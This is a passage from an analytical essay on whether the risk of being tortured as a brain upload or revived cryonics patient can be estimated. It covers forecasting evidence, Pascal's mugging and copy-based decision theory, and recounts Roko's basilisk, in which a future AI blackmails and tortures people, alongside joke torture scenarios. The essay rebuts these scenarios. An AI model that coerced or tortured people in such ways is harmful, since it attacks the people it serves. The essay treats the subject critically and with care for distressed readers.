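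The reply about accountability looks weaker after these results. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction. So a track record on AI progress is worth having, but so far it hasn't shown whose estimate of the long-term risk to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the same tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that tournaments are badly suited to these questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

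A few forecasts are old enough to check over decades. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined judgments that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and the invention of mind uploading would not be a slow change. Such evidence is also scarce. The blogger niplav quotes a 2019 review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found that long-range forecasters rarely express their confidence as a number, and that in most cases nobody can compare the results with a simple baseline.

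For rare events over shorter periods, *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) uses data from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on future events. It compares the market's implied probability that inflation would exceed 0.4% with the official figures. In the 14 cases with the lowest probabilities, the average probability was also 0.4%, and inflation exceeded the threshold in one of them (7.1%). That rate is about 18 times the average probability, but if the market's probabilities had been exactly right, there would still have been about a 5% chance of at least one such case. Even with real money at stake and official statistics to check against, 14 cases are too few to show whether a probability of 0.4% was right. The market's probabilities did rank the risk well, since inflation exceeded the threshold in 76.9% of the cases where they were highest.

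Even within a single field such as weather, a good general record doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts of extreme events. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites a demonstration that a forecast can pass the standard tests of calibration, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted, without giving reliable probabilities for extreme events.

Most of this suggests that people are too sure of themselves, though not always in the same direction. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. They were especially prone to false positives (thinking something was true when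 it wasn't). Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. These were quick survey answers, and other researchers who studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman's result is therefore better evidence about gut feelings than about careful analysis, but many people have only a gut feeling about how likely they are to be tortured in a computer.

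*Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes ample evidence of a related bias, in which people's probability estimates are oversensitive to rare events. People also tend to give unlikely outcomes too much weight when they choose from a description, but often too little when they choose from their own experience. Everybody who is afraid of being tortured as an upload knows about it only from descriptions, often vivid ones. This is some reason to expect their estimates to be too high, though it doesn't show by how much.

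### From extinction to torture

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about reference classes and missing theories apply at least as strongly to the torture of uploads, for which there isn't even a forecasting tournament. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. A forum thread about being tortured in a computer presumably attracts people who find the idea frightening, so averaging its numbers wouldn't produce a neutral estimate.

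Their argument about legitimacy applies less easily to private decisions. They think a government must be able to explain its restrictions to the people it burdens, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private parties make decisions. Somebody deciding whether to sign a cryonics contract doesn't have to convince the public, so they can use a rough credence that would be a poor basis for a law. They also defend forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is well defined. The corresponding milestones here would be emulating a worm or a mouse.

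The numbers from the extinction debate shouldn't be used for the risk of torture, because extinction and the torture of uploads can each happen without the other. The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore neither an estimate of the risk of torture nor an upper limit on it.

Unlike extinction, which could happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts, crimes against uploads could happen many times in a society able to record them. There are no cases to count yet. If uploads became common, an insurer might be able to make a decent estimate by 2150 of how often brain files like mine are stolen and tortured, though its records still wouldn't show whether an upload of me would be the same person as me.

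## Whether one can choose without knowing the number

Someone considering cryonic storage, or one day an upload, has to choose without a reliable figure for the risk of torture. But people make plenty of good decisions without knowing the probabilities. If a shop is giving away umbrellas and I don't mind carrying one, I can take one without checking the forecast, because I will be better off if it rains and no worse off if it stays dry.

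Storage and uploading differ in what a person gives up by refusing. Storage begins after death from some other cause, so the alternative is burial or cremation, and neither option shortens anyone's life. Someone who refuses an upload goes on living with the brain they have.

### Storage as a free umbrella

Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics, argued for it in 1964 much as I argued for the umbrella. On his argument, the frozen customers at worst stay dead, as they would have in the grave, and at best wake up to a long and wonderful life. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, calls this the standard argument and reports that cryonics organisations still promote it. In game theory terms, it treats storage as weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as burial in every case and better in at least one.

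| | Never revived | Revived into a good life | Revived into a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | No further life | A long, good life | Lasting misery with no way out |
| Burial | No further life | No further life | No further life |

Ettinger's argument covers only the first two columns, and Story adds the third. He defines a trap as a situation in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and they cannot leave it. In one of his examples, future humans or an AI revive a customer and do agonising research on them to learn about the past. In another, a technology company uploads the customer to a virtual world that runs 10,000 times faster than normal and doesn't let its profitable residents leave. The company runs the world for 50 years, which the customer experiences as 500,000 years of unbearable tedium.

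Story doesn't have to say how likely any of this is, because a claim of dominance must hold in every column, and one column in which storage is worse defeats it. This is probably the clearest example in the debate of a conclusion about torture that doesn't require a probability.

It does require judgment about which columns belong in the table. Story leaves out simulators who punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no available evidence supports the idea. He keeps the cruel researchers because we know that intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it suits them, and a revived person would be a rare source of information about the past. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but it still involves probability, because someone has to decide how much evidence an outcome needs to count as a "live possibility".

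A supporter could also drop the word "dominant" and say that the trap is so unlikely that storage is as good as free of risk. Many supporters already treat the price, $80,000 or more, in a similar way, as insignificant next to the possible benefit. But this is a different argument, because it compares how likely and how large the outcomes are. Story points out that its supporters then need reasons to think traps are unlikely. It isn't enough that today's cryonics organisations care about their customers, since somebody else may be in charge by the time revival is possible. Kind revivers would not rule out a trap either, because a rule that protects most residents of a virtual world could leave a visitor from another century stuck there.

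Burial doesn't dominate storage either, since storage has the better outcome in the second column. Story takes no position on whether a person should sign up. He thinks storage might still be a good risky bet, though highly risk-averse people may not want it.

He also objects to the word "good" in the middle column. Living in a distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes what a person wants as well as what they know. Someone from 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, and we may be no better able to judge life after revival. This makes a calculation harder, because the value of the good outcome is uncertain too. Signing up could still be rational, since a person could do it out of curiosity.

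### Agar's bet on uploading

A healthy person who chooses to upload risks losing their life. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar presents the choice as a bet on which of two men is right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects computers to think and people to move into them, while the philosopher John Searle denies that computers can think. If Kurzweil is right, the person who uploads gets a longer life and a much better mind, but if Searle is right, that person has died and been replaced by a machine with no experiences.

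Agar accepts that this bet needs probabilities, because the stakes in uploading are finite. In Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument for believing in God, the reward for believers is infinite, so any chance of it above zero is supposed to be enough. Agar imagines somebody who is 80% sure that Kurzweil is right, and argues that the remaining 20% chance that he is wrong, or even a smaller one, is enough to make uploading irrational.

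We can work out what he has to assume. If $G$ is what a person gains from uploading when Kurzweil is right, and $L$ is what they lose when Searle is right, refusing is better when

$$0.2\,L>0.8\,G,$$

that is, when the loss is more than four times the gain. With a 5% credence in Searle's view, the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain. Agar argues that the loss will be very large, because by the time anyone can upload, medicine may let people live for a thousand years without it. They could also have other enhancements that leave the brain intact, which makes $G$ smaller. He admits that a person about to die of cancer has much less to lose.

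Agar's bad outcome is death, so someone who fears torture has to add the possibility that Kurzweil is right about computers and the uploaded person ends up under the control of someone who would torture them. Unlike Agar's worry about death, the fear of torture also applies to the cancer patient.

### A sum from a forum

In the online discussion of s-risks in which a frightened poster arrived at a 25% chance of vengeful AI, one of the people who replied tried to show that the balance was favourable. He put the chance of eternal torture at one in a million. He guessed that the worst pain is ten to a hundred times as bad as the best experiences are good, and took the higher figure to be cautious. On the other side, he put the chance of a very good long-term future at about 50%. His sum was

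$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.000001\times 100}=5{,}000,$$

so he expected 5,000 times as much pleasure as suffering.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the inputs. Suppose the torture is $w$ times as bad as the good future is good. With a 50% chance of the good future, the expected harm equals the expected benefit when the risk of torture is $0.5/w$.

| How much worse the torture is than the good future is good | Risk at which the two sides balance |
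|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 0.5% |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1 in 2 million |
| Without limit | Any risk above zero |

At a weight of 100, the risk could be 5,000 times higher than he thought before the suffering outweighed the pleasure. His own later estimate of more than 1% exceeds even that. A risk of 1% gives $0.01\times100=1$ against 0.5, which makes the suffering twice as large as the pleasure. But by then he was thinking of milder suffering. If it deserves a weight of only 10, pleasure is ahead by 5 to 1 again, so the answer has reversed twice after two changes to the inputs that both look plausible.

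His weight also covers only how intense the pain is. If the torture lasts a thousand times as long as the good life, a weight of 100 becomes 100,000.

The sum was about the future of everybody, and it has to change before it can help with storage. Let $r$ be the chance that somebody revives the customer, and $t$ the chance of torment given revival. To keep things simple, assume that every revival is either good or a torment, and count having no further life as zero. The value of storage is then

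$$r\,\big[(1-t)-t\,w\big].$$

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on $r$. Two people who agree about $t$ and $w$, and don't care about the fee, should make the same choice even if one thinks cryonics has a 1 in 2 chance of working and the other thinks it has a 1 in 567 chance. The participant who cared only about the proportion of revivals that are terrible was right that the chance of revival doesn't matter here, as long as burial rules out revival. The work on synapses and scanning costs matters for deciding whether storage is worth the money, but not for deciding whether fear of torture is a good reason to refuse it.

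The illustrative probabilities of torment ran from 0.001 to 0.05. At 0.001, storage is the better choice if $w$ is below 999, and at 0.05 if it is below 19. Someone who can only give that range, which is one use for an imprecise probability, can still choose storage if they think the torment is less than 19 times as bad as the good life is good, or reject it if they think the torment is more than 999 times as bad. Between those values, they need a better estimate or some other way to choose.

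### Pascal's mugging

The last row of the table raises a general problem about decisions. Bostrom gave it its best-known form, Pascal's mugging. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* tells a version in which a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises in return to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. You don't believe him. But if you give his story even one chance in a trillion, the expected number of lives saved is 1,000, which is an excellent return on pocket change. If you lower your credence to one in a quintillion, he can just as easily promise to save a million times as many people, which brings the expected number back to 1,000.

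Anyone who describes torture in a computer can likewise make it longer by adding zeros to the number of years. Story's virtual world turned 50 years into 500,000, and someone else could make it 500 million by imagining a faster computer. If the badness of torture grows in proportion to its length, and our credence in a story falls more slowly than that length grows, the least believable stories come to dominate the decision.

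Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is harder than it sounds to refuse to let tiny probabilities carry so much weight. In their main example, the devil offers a dying person a series of trades. The person starts with a ticket for one more happy year. Each trade makes the prize ten times longer and its probability 0.1% lower, and each looks worth taking. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ happy years that had less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working.

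Beckstead and Thomas note that the same puzzle arises with years of suffering. The first option is one year of suffering for certain, the second is ten years with a probability of 0.999, the third is a hundred years with a probability of about 0.998, and so on. Each option seems worse than the one before. If each is, and if "worse than" is transitive, then the last option, a tiny chance of an unimaginably long torment, is worse than a certain year of suffering. They call a person who accepts this negatively reckless. Such a person would choose the certain year to avoid a risk of less than one in $10^{21}$.

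Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either hold that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in length, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny that "worse than" is transitive. If it isn't transitive, A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C.

The usual way to be timid is to set a limit on how bad an outcome can be, so that beyond a certain length, further years of torture add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this, because an extra year of a bad life doesn't seem to get less bad as the years go by. If the limit applies to the world's total suffering, further suffering also counts for less when there has already been a great deal of it. The best action today could then depend on how much people suffered in the distant past, which we can't affect. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*,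 gives ancient Egypt as an example and uses the problem to defend fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure thing if the stakes are high enough. This objection has less force against a cryonics customer who is thinking only of their own future, since they have no reason to include Egyptian suffering in the total.

Another option is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, but one can divide a risk into parts that each fall below it. Suppose I ignore anything below one in a million, and I think revival from storage, theft of a file and reconstruction from records each carry a one in 2 million risk of torture. I can ignore each of them. But if I count them together, as "torture by any route", the risk is about one in 667,000 and I have to take it seriously. The facts are the same in both cases, so the threshold is useless without a rule for how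 to divide up the future.

Kaczmarek thinks the mistake is to look only at the size of the probability. He compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but Kaczmarek would still hand over his change. He proposes that people may ignore outlandish outcomes, meaning those that happen only on accounts of the world they scarcely believe. Magic spells are outlandish in this sense, but freak weather isn't.

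Torture of an upload is closer to the weather than to an outlandish story. It would need a working emulation, which most of the neuroscientists in the survey didn't rule out, and a cruel or careless owner. It becomes outlandish only when the torture is supposed to last extremely long. Even at 10,000 times normal speed, a torment of $10^{50}$ years would need a computer that keeps running long after the last stars have burned out. Kaczmarek's proposal therefore puts a rough limit on how bad the torture can be in the calculation, but it doesn't let anyone ignore the risk. The proposal is also somewhat vague. He concedes that he can't define "outlandish" without appealing to probability, and people who disagree about physics or minds will disagree about what the word covers.

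In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) keep ordinary decision theory and propose a "many muggers" solution. The mugger is only the improbable benefactor you happen to have noticed. Others you haven't thought of might reward you for keeping your money, and if they are about as likely, his promise gives you no reason to pay. The same reply works against a story in which some future power tortures everyone who signed a cryonics contract, because it is just as easy to imagine a power that tortures everyone who didn't. It works less well against Story's cruel researchers, since they can get hold of people who chose storage much more easily than people who chose cremation.

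Philosophers haven't settled the wider dispute. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism count against only the less plausible moderate views, while others are problems for fanatics too, so we can stop worrying about tiny chances of enormous value. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also covers tiny chances of extreme disaster, and finds something strange in every consistent view. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that reason permits a range of attitudes to such chances and rules out only the most sweeping versions of either side. It adds that in real decisions almost any reasonable view will often agree with expected value.

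A cryonics customer may be able to choose without resolving the hard cases in this literature, which involve probabilities like one in $10^{21}$. The illustrative risks for an upload were much larger, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, and many ordinary precautions address risks of that size. It would be odd to ignore such a risk or to let it override everything else.

### Aeons of good life

People in online discussions of uploading often point out that a computer that could torture somebody for a billion years could also give them a billion good years. Today a person can suffer or enjoy life for a few decades at most. They argue that if we wouldn't let the bare possibility of torture govern our choices now, a future in which both suffering and enjoyment last longer gives us no new reason to.

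There is something right in this. If a good outcome and a bad one both last $N$ years, and every year counts the same, the value of accepting an upload is

$$q\,N-p\,w\,N,$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the chances of the good and the bad outcome. Changing $N$ makes the total larger or smaller but can't turn a positive total into a negative one. "A billion years" sounds like an overwhelming reason to refuse, but on these assumptions it adds nothing to the case that "a hundred years" hadn't already made.

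The argument doesn't show that the two chances are equal, and it gives no figure for either. It also fails if $N$ is infinite, because the sum then subtracts one infinity from another, which is undefined.

One participant replied that he was risk-averse. He preferred an even chance of 100 happy years or 100 years of torture to an even chance of a million years of either, because the bad outcome of the first was less bad. He thought that each extra happy year adds less good than the one before, while each extra year of torture adds more harm. The invention of uploading therefore scared him, because it made both the good and the bad outcomes more extreme.

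We can illustrate a milder version of this with two invented functions, where $N$ happy years have a value of $\sqrt N$ and $N$ years of torture have a value of $-N$. If the chance of the good outcome is 50% and the chance of torture is one in a million, then for 100 years the expected good is 5 and the expected harm is 0.0001, a ratio of 50,000 to 1. For a million years the ratio is 500 to 1, and at 250 billion years the two are equal. So length does matter to a risk-averse person, and the symmetry argument is wrong about them, but with these inputs only a very long future would change the choice.

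It isn't obvious that happy years should count for less and less. People get tired of pleasures partly because of how their brains work, and an upload's brain might be adjustable. But if torturers can adjust it as well, this possibility favours neither side.

A different reply, from one person in the s-risk discussion, is that no amount of later bliss could make up for a hundred years of the worst possible suffering. The man who had done the calculation answered that evolution made pain more vivid to us than joy because worriers survived, and that we can't properly imagine very long or very intense pleasure. The first person had experienced both prolonged pain and prolonged pleasure, and thought this should count as evidence. That is reasonable, because most people who write about these trade-offs have felt neither the worst pain nor the best pleasure, so their ratios of 10 or 100 are guesses.

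Giving torture a high weight is very different from giving it unlimited weight. A person who gave it unlimited weight would have to choose a holiday, a job and a bank by whichever carried the least risk of torture, even if the risks differed only at the twentieth decimal place. Nobody knows those risks to even one decimal place, so the rule would make every decision depend on the least reliable estimates available, and it couldn't give the certainty that makes it attractive.

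Being unsure doesn't fully avoid this. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle doubt about values by averaging over theories, as expected utility theory recommends, anyone with any credence at all in a reckless theory has to act recklessly. Someone who is 99% sure that a weight of about 100 is right, and gives 1% credence to an unlimited weight, ends up with an unlimited average. I think this is more a reason to doubt averaging than a reason to act recklessly, but anyone who does average needs to set a ceiling on the weight first.

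### Deciding as a group of copies

In all these sums, the person who chooses is also the one tortured. For an upload, that brings back the question of which copy, if any, is me. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong thinks that people facing copies can often choose without answering it. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), he argues that an agent who may be one of several copies can choose without a probability of being a particular copy. The agent needs only the ordinary probabilities that an outsider would use, a set of values, and the knowledge that identical copies in identical situations will make the same choice.

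One of his cases adapts well to uploads. A company tosses a fair coin and runs one upload if it lands heads, or two in identical rooms if it lands tails. Nobody tells the uploads how the coin landed. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 if it landed tails. How much should an upload pay for the coupon?

The traditional approach is to ask how confident an upload should be that the coin landed tails. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. Some say one half, because the coin was fair and somebody would wake up either way. Others say two-thirds, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

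Armstrong asks which policy the uploads would want all of them to follow. Suppose they care about their total winnings. If the price is $x$, tails brings two gains of $1-x$ and heads brings one loss of $x$, so the policy of buying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times2(1-x)-\tfrac12\,x=1-\tfrac32\,x.$$

They should buy at any price below about 67p. If they care about the average upload instead, the two gains after tails count as one, and buying is worth

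$$\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12\,x=\tfrac12-x.$$

They should then buy only below 50p. At 60p, the first group buys and the second doesn't. The two groups agree on every fact, including the chance of tails, and neither has had to decide how likely they are to be the second upload.

We can apply this to the clinic that scans you, runs three copies and knows that somebody will torture one of them. We count a comfortable life as 1 and the victim's as $-w$. If you refuse, there is one comfortable life, yours. If you accept, there are three comfortable lives and one victim. Somebody who cares about the total accepts only if $w$ is less than 2. Somebody who cares about the average refuses whatever $w$ is, because accepting always lowers the average from 1. Somebody who cares only about the body that walks home doesn't mind either way. None of them needs to know whether the risk to you is 1/4 or 1 in order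 to choose.

Armstrong's method removes only the credence about which copy you are. The coupon calculation still uses the one-half chance of tails, and the clinic example works without a probability only because you know the plan in advance. A person considering a real upload would still need to estimate how likely it is that anyone will torture the copies.

Many decision theorists would object to treating all the uploads as choosing together. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what their own choice brings about. My buying a coupon doesn't cause the upload in the next room to buy one, so on this view I shouldn't count its winnings as a result of my decision. Armstrong replies that even a causal agent would want their future copies to choose as a group, and would commit them to it beforehand if possible. This is persuasive if the original person plans ahead,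 but less so to an upload that wakes with no such commitment and sees no reason to act as if it had one.

Some later work suggests that the causal agent can reach the same choices in another way. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) finds that in problems where the winnings add up, causal agents who give tails a probability of two-thirds always maximise their expected total payout, while those who give it one half sometimes don't. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) investigates how far one can extend this by changing the rules for self-locating credences, for example by letting them cover a person's future actions. But if people choose the credence because it leads to the right decision, it looks more like an expression of their goals, as Adlam takes it to be, than a discovery about who they are.

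I think the more serious objection for somebody who fears torture is about selfishness, because they usually want to know whether to worry about themselves, not what happens in total or on average. Armstrong finds that "selfish" has two meanings here, which lead to different prices for the coupon. An upload that values only its own physical continuation gives no weight to the case where the coin landed heads and the company ran the other upload, and it pays up to 67p. An upload that values whoever has its psychology cares about the single upload after heads, whichever one the company ran, and pays only up to 50p.

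So a selfish person has to choose between a bodily and a psychological idea of themselves before they can use the method, which was supposed to avoid that question about identity. Armstrong thinks selfishness isn't a stable notion anyway, and that we should instead start from what a person cares about and derive a useful idea of identity from that. This may be good advice for someone who already knows how much they care about their copies, but it gives no starting point to someone who would care about a copy only if it were really them.

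## How to estimate and discuss such a risk

Someone deciding whether to be cryonically stored can use a rough guess of the risk. If they post the guess on a forum, other people may rely on it, and some of them may already be frightened. What a careful speaker should say depends on their view of whether such a risk can have a probability.

Someone who thinks the question is meaningless shouldn't give a probability, not even 0. They should say which word has no rule for applying it here, usually "me", so that the listener knows how much of the question they are dismissing. They should also address the fear, because a person losing sleep over the question won't necessarily sleep better after hearing that it is badly formed. It may help more to ask what the person expects to happen, since the answer is often an ordinary forecast, such as that a company will misuse their brain scan.

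A forecaster should give the event, a date, the conditions the estimate assumes, the evidence and a range. The conditions matter because a storage contract can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter about the study of existential risk, recommends that scholars openly acknowledge the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses. That seems even more necessary when the assumptions include a theory of personal identity.

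Someone who relies on self-location should state which principle they are using and whom they are counting. They could replace "I'm almost certainly simulated" with "If 999 of every 1,000 people with experiences like mine are simulated, and I should give equal credence to being each of them, then my credence that I'm simulated should be 0.999." A listener can then object to the 999-in-1,000 estimate or to the indifference principle, and can see that neither implies anything about torture.

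### Rewriting one claim

Someone who writes, "There is a 30% chance that I will be tortured by an AI," hasn't said whether the AI would torture their living body or an upload, by what date, or how bad the treatment would have to be to count as torture. They may also mean the risk if they are revived, which can be far higher than their overall risk.

The sentence could stand for any of these statements:

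| Statement | Can anyone check it? | By what observation? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will torture me in my present body before 2060 | Yes | I will know, and so may the people around me |
| Somebody will emulate a human brain before 2100, and the emulation will recall what that person learned | Yes | Independent researchers test the emulation against records of the person's life |
| A storage company will still hold my preserved brain in 2100 | Yes | An inspector looks |
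| A court will find before 2100 that somebody tortured an upload | Yes | Anyone can read the judgment |
| Somebody will torture an upload of my brain before 2100 | In part | A seized machine could confirm it, but an ordinary search could miss a secret copy |
| That upload would feel pain | Not by any agreed test | People disagree about what its behaviour would show |
| That upload would be me | No | People can agree on every observation and still disagree |
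| I am already in a simulation | Perhaps, if it is true | The simulators could announce themselves, but their silence proves nothing |

The statement about a court is useful because it concerns a public event instead of a secret one, so two forecasters could compare their records on it. It can't replace the statement about my own upload, because courts miss crimes and most of the cases would involve somebody else's upload.

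Anyone who gives a credence for "that upload would be me" should first say which theory of identity they are using.

Using the illustrative inputs from the step-by-step forecast, a person with a storage contract might write: "I think there is between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100 chance that somebody will run an upload of my brain and keep it in lasting torment. I multiplied four guesses, and I have almost no evidence for the one about torment. I'm assuming that nobody passes new laws to protect uploads. I'd count the upload as me because it would have my memories, but you may not." The statement should also include a date, and if the date were early, the person would have to lower the guess about feasibility. The statement is less striking than "30%", but readers can see which parts to dispute.

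### Roko's post

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known about it but hadn't done enough to help. People called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put you in danger.

The threat seems to work backwards in time. To explain how it could, Roko used a decision theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. This theory differs from causal decision theory when, for example, two exact copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if neither does, they get $1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $15. Under causal decision theory, each copy should refuse to cooperate, because its choice can't affect the other's. Under Yudkowsky's theory, both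 should cooperate, because exact copies will make the same choice.

Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the next step with Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, an AI that doesn't exist yet. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly, including that it will treat her badly unless she leaves him a large sum of money, she seems to have a reason to pay before anybody builds him. Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent AI might likewise punish people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. He concluded that nobody should build that kind of AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that later retellings often reversed his argument, presenting it as a threat meant to raise money for AI research.

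Other users mostly rejected the argument, with good reason. Once the AI exists, torturing people for their past choices uses resources and can't change those choices. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's theory can reply that the link between Alice and Bob doesn't have to be causal, but Alice still needs to know Bob's program in great detail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. The AI would also do better to let people believe the threat and then not carry it out. And if people firmly ignore such threats, there is no point in making them. Nobody has turned this into a complete formal theory, but a person alive today can't know the exact program of an AI that doesn't exist, whichever decision theory is right.

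### The deletion and the distress

Roko said in the discussion that the idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a reply that *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to 24 July 2010. He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant AIs a motive to carry out blackmail. He then deleted the post and its comments, and kept the topic off the site for several years.

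Yudkowsky later said he had been foolish to shout and had never thought Roko's version was right. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify exposing them to it.

The ban made the idea famous. Outsiders assumed LessWrong users believed the argument because their founder had banned it, and the users couldn't explain on their own site why they didn't believe it. By 2014 the webcomic xkcd had mentioned it and the magazine Slate had called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

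It is hard to tell how many people were distressed. A MetaFilter discussion, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), opened with a claim that some people had suffered "serious psychological distress". It also quoted a claim that some LessWrong users were trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them. Wikipedia's article later mentioned nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited for this and found that none supported it. He thought the story had probably grown from the one person with nightmares, by way of a newspaper's report of a rumour.

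According to Gwern, only a few LessWrong users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. One commenter had the impression that the person who was badly upset was prone to anxiety and obsession. The evidence suggests that one person was very frightened, and perhaps a few others were too, but nobody counted them, and the ban may have kept other people quiet.

### Joke scenarios

That same month, LessWrong users started a mock "monthly" thread for contrived stories about infinite torture. In one story, a cosmic ray reverses the goals of a benevolent AI, which then does the opposite of what humanity wants for the lifetime of the universe. In another, a button traps whoever presses it in Ohio for quadrillions of years. The user who posted it asked whether readers shouldn't give this a probability of at least 1%, since somebody might become emperor of the universe and make it happen just to prove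 a point.

The Ohio story is a good parody of a real mistake, thinking that a scenario deserves a noticeable probability because somebody has described it. Somebody replied by suggesting a chain letter about something very good, to raise its probability in the same way. In the MetaFilter discussion, somebody argued that an AI that punishes people who did help to create it is just as easy to imagine as Roko's AI. This is the same argument as the "many muggers" solution to Pascal's mugger.

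One user in the joke thread complained that the site's torture stories reflected an obsession with things that might happen but probably won't. Another replied that torture was only a convenient stand-in for something very bad, and that hardly anyone there expected it to happen. That is a fair defence of thought experiments such as Elga's, but the jokes may not reassure a reader who is already afraid. Such a reader may come away with several new scenarios to worry about and the impression that people will laugh at them if they ask for help.

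### Replies to a frightened poster

Some years later, a LessWrong poster wrote that they had been "stuck on s-risks for over a month". They feared that an AI would torture humanity until the end of time, and thought that even one chance in a billion mattered because the harm would be so severe. They also wrote about suicide.

None of the arguments about uploads, copies or simulations supports acting on suicidal thoughts, however high or low the estimated risk. Anyone having such thoughts should talk to somebody now. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123, and in Australia they can call Lifeline on 13 11 14. People elsewhere can contact a local crisis line or a doctor, and anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

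One person who replied addressed the poster's fear before the argument. They said that the poster's body was reacting to a possibility as if it were a physical threat nearby, and that it is hard to think carefully in that state. They suggested breathing more slowly, taking a break from whatever set off the anxiety, and observing the physical sensations neutrally. They then called the expected value "a question mark", meaning that it is completely unknown, not just that it has a wide margin of error. They argued that nobody should sacrifice their life, or the wellbeing of the people around them, over a calculation with unknown inputs. The poster called the reply excellent and said it helped.

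Another person thought the poster had negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad possibilities than to good ones. He said this lets a very small chance of disaster occupy someone's mind more than a much larger chance of a good future, and he cited the calculation that put pleasure ahead of suffering by 5,000 to 1. The poster was grateful, but he soon brought up vengeful language models and the 25% estimate, and raised his own figure. Reassurance that depends on a particular number may last only until somebody thinks of another scenario.

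The advice at the end of the exchange was better than the arithmetic. He told the poster that acting on thoughts of suicide would be a huge mistake, urged them to talk to other people too, and offered to speak by phone the next day. The poster, who had found that people around them struggled to understand the fear, thanked him for his time.

Someone else had overcome a similar fear by concluding that personal identity is an illusion, so the suffering of a future self is no more real than anybody else's. The poster didn't follow this and said that their individuality still felt real. Parfit's ideas about identity may comfort people who already find them convincing, but they are not much immediate help to someone in distress. Other people recommended taking a few weeks away from the subject and spending some time outdoors. A few offered new speculation about simulations, which seems a poor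 response to somebody who is frightened of them.

### Research on distress about AI

Recent figures on distress about AI cover much more than torture. According to a 2026 mental health report by Thriveworks, a therapy company, about 1 in 4 Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, and the figure doesn't show what people were anxious about. Thriveworks also cites a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open of more than 20,000 American adults, in which people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. But using AI isn't the same as fearing it, and anxious people may use it more.

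People who want to feel better don't have to wait for someone to calculate the risk, and the practical advice is mostly the same as for other worries. United Nations University's *Worried about AI?* suggests spending less time on screens and keeping up with progress in regulation without reading about it constantly. In *AI*, the blogger thezvi compares the present with the Cold War, when nuclear war was a small but real risk. He thinks such a risk shouldn't radically change people's lives unless they can affect it, and that normal life is worth living. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources updated in April 2023, aims for a stability that would last even if the chance of making AI safe fell to zero.

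### Vivid stories

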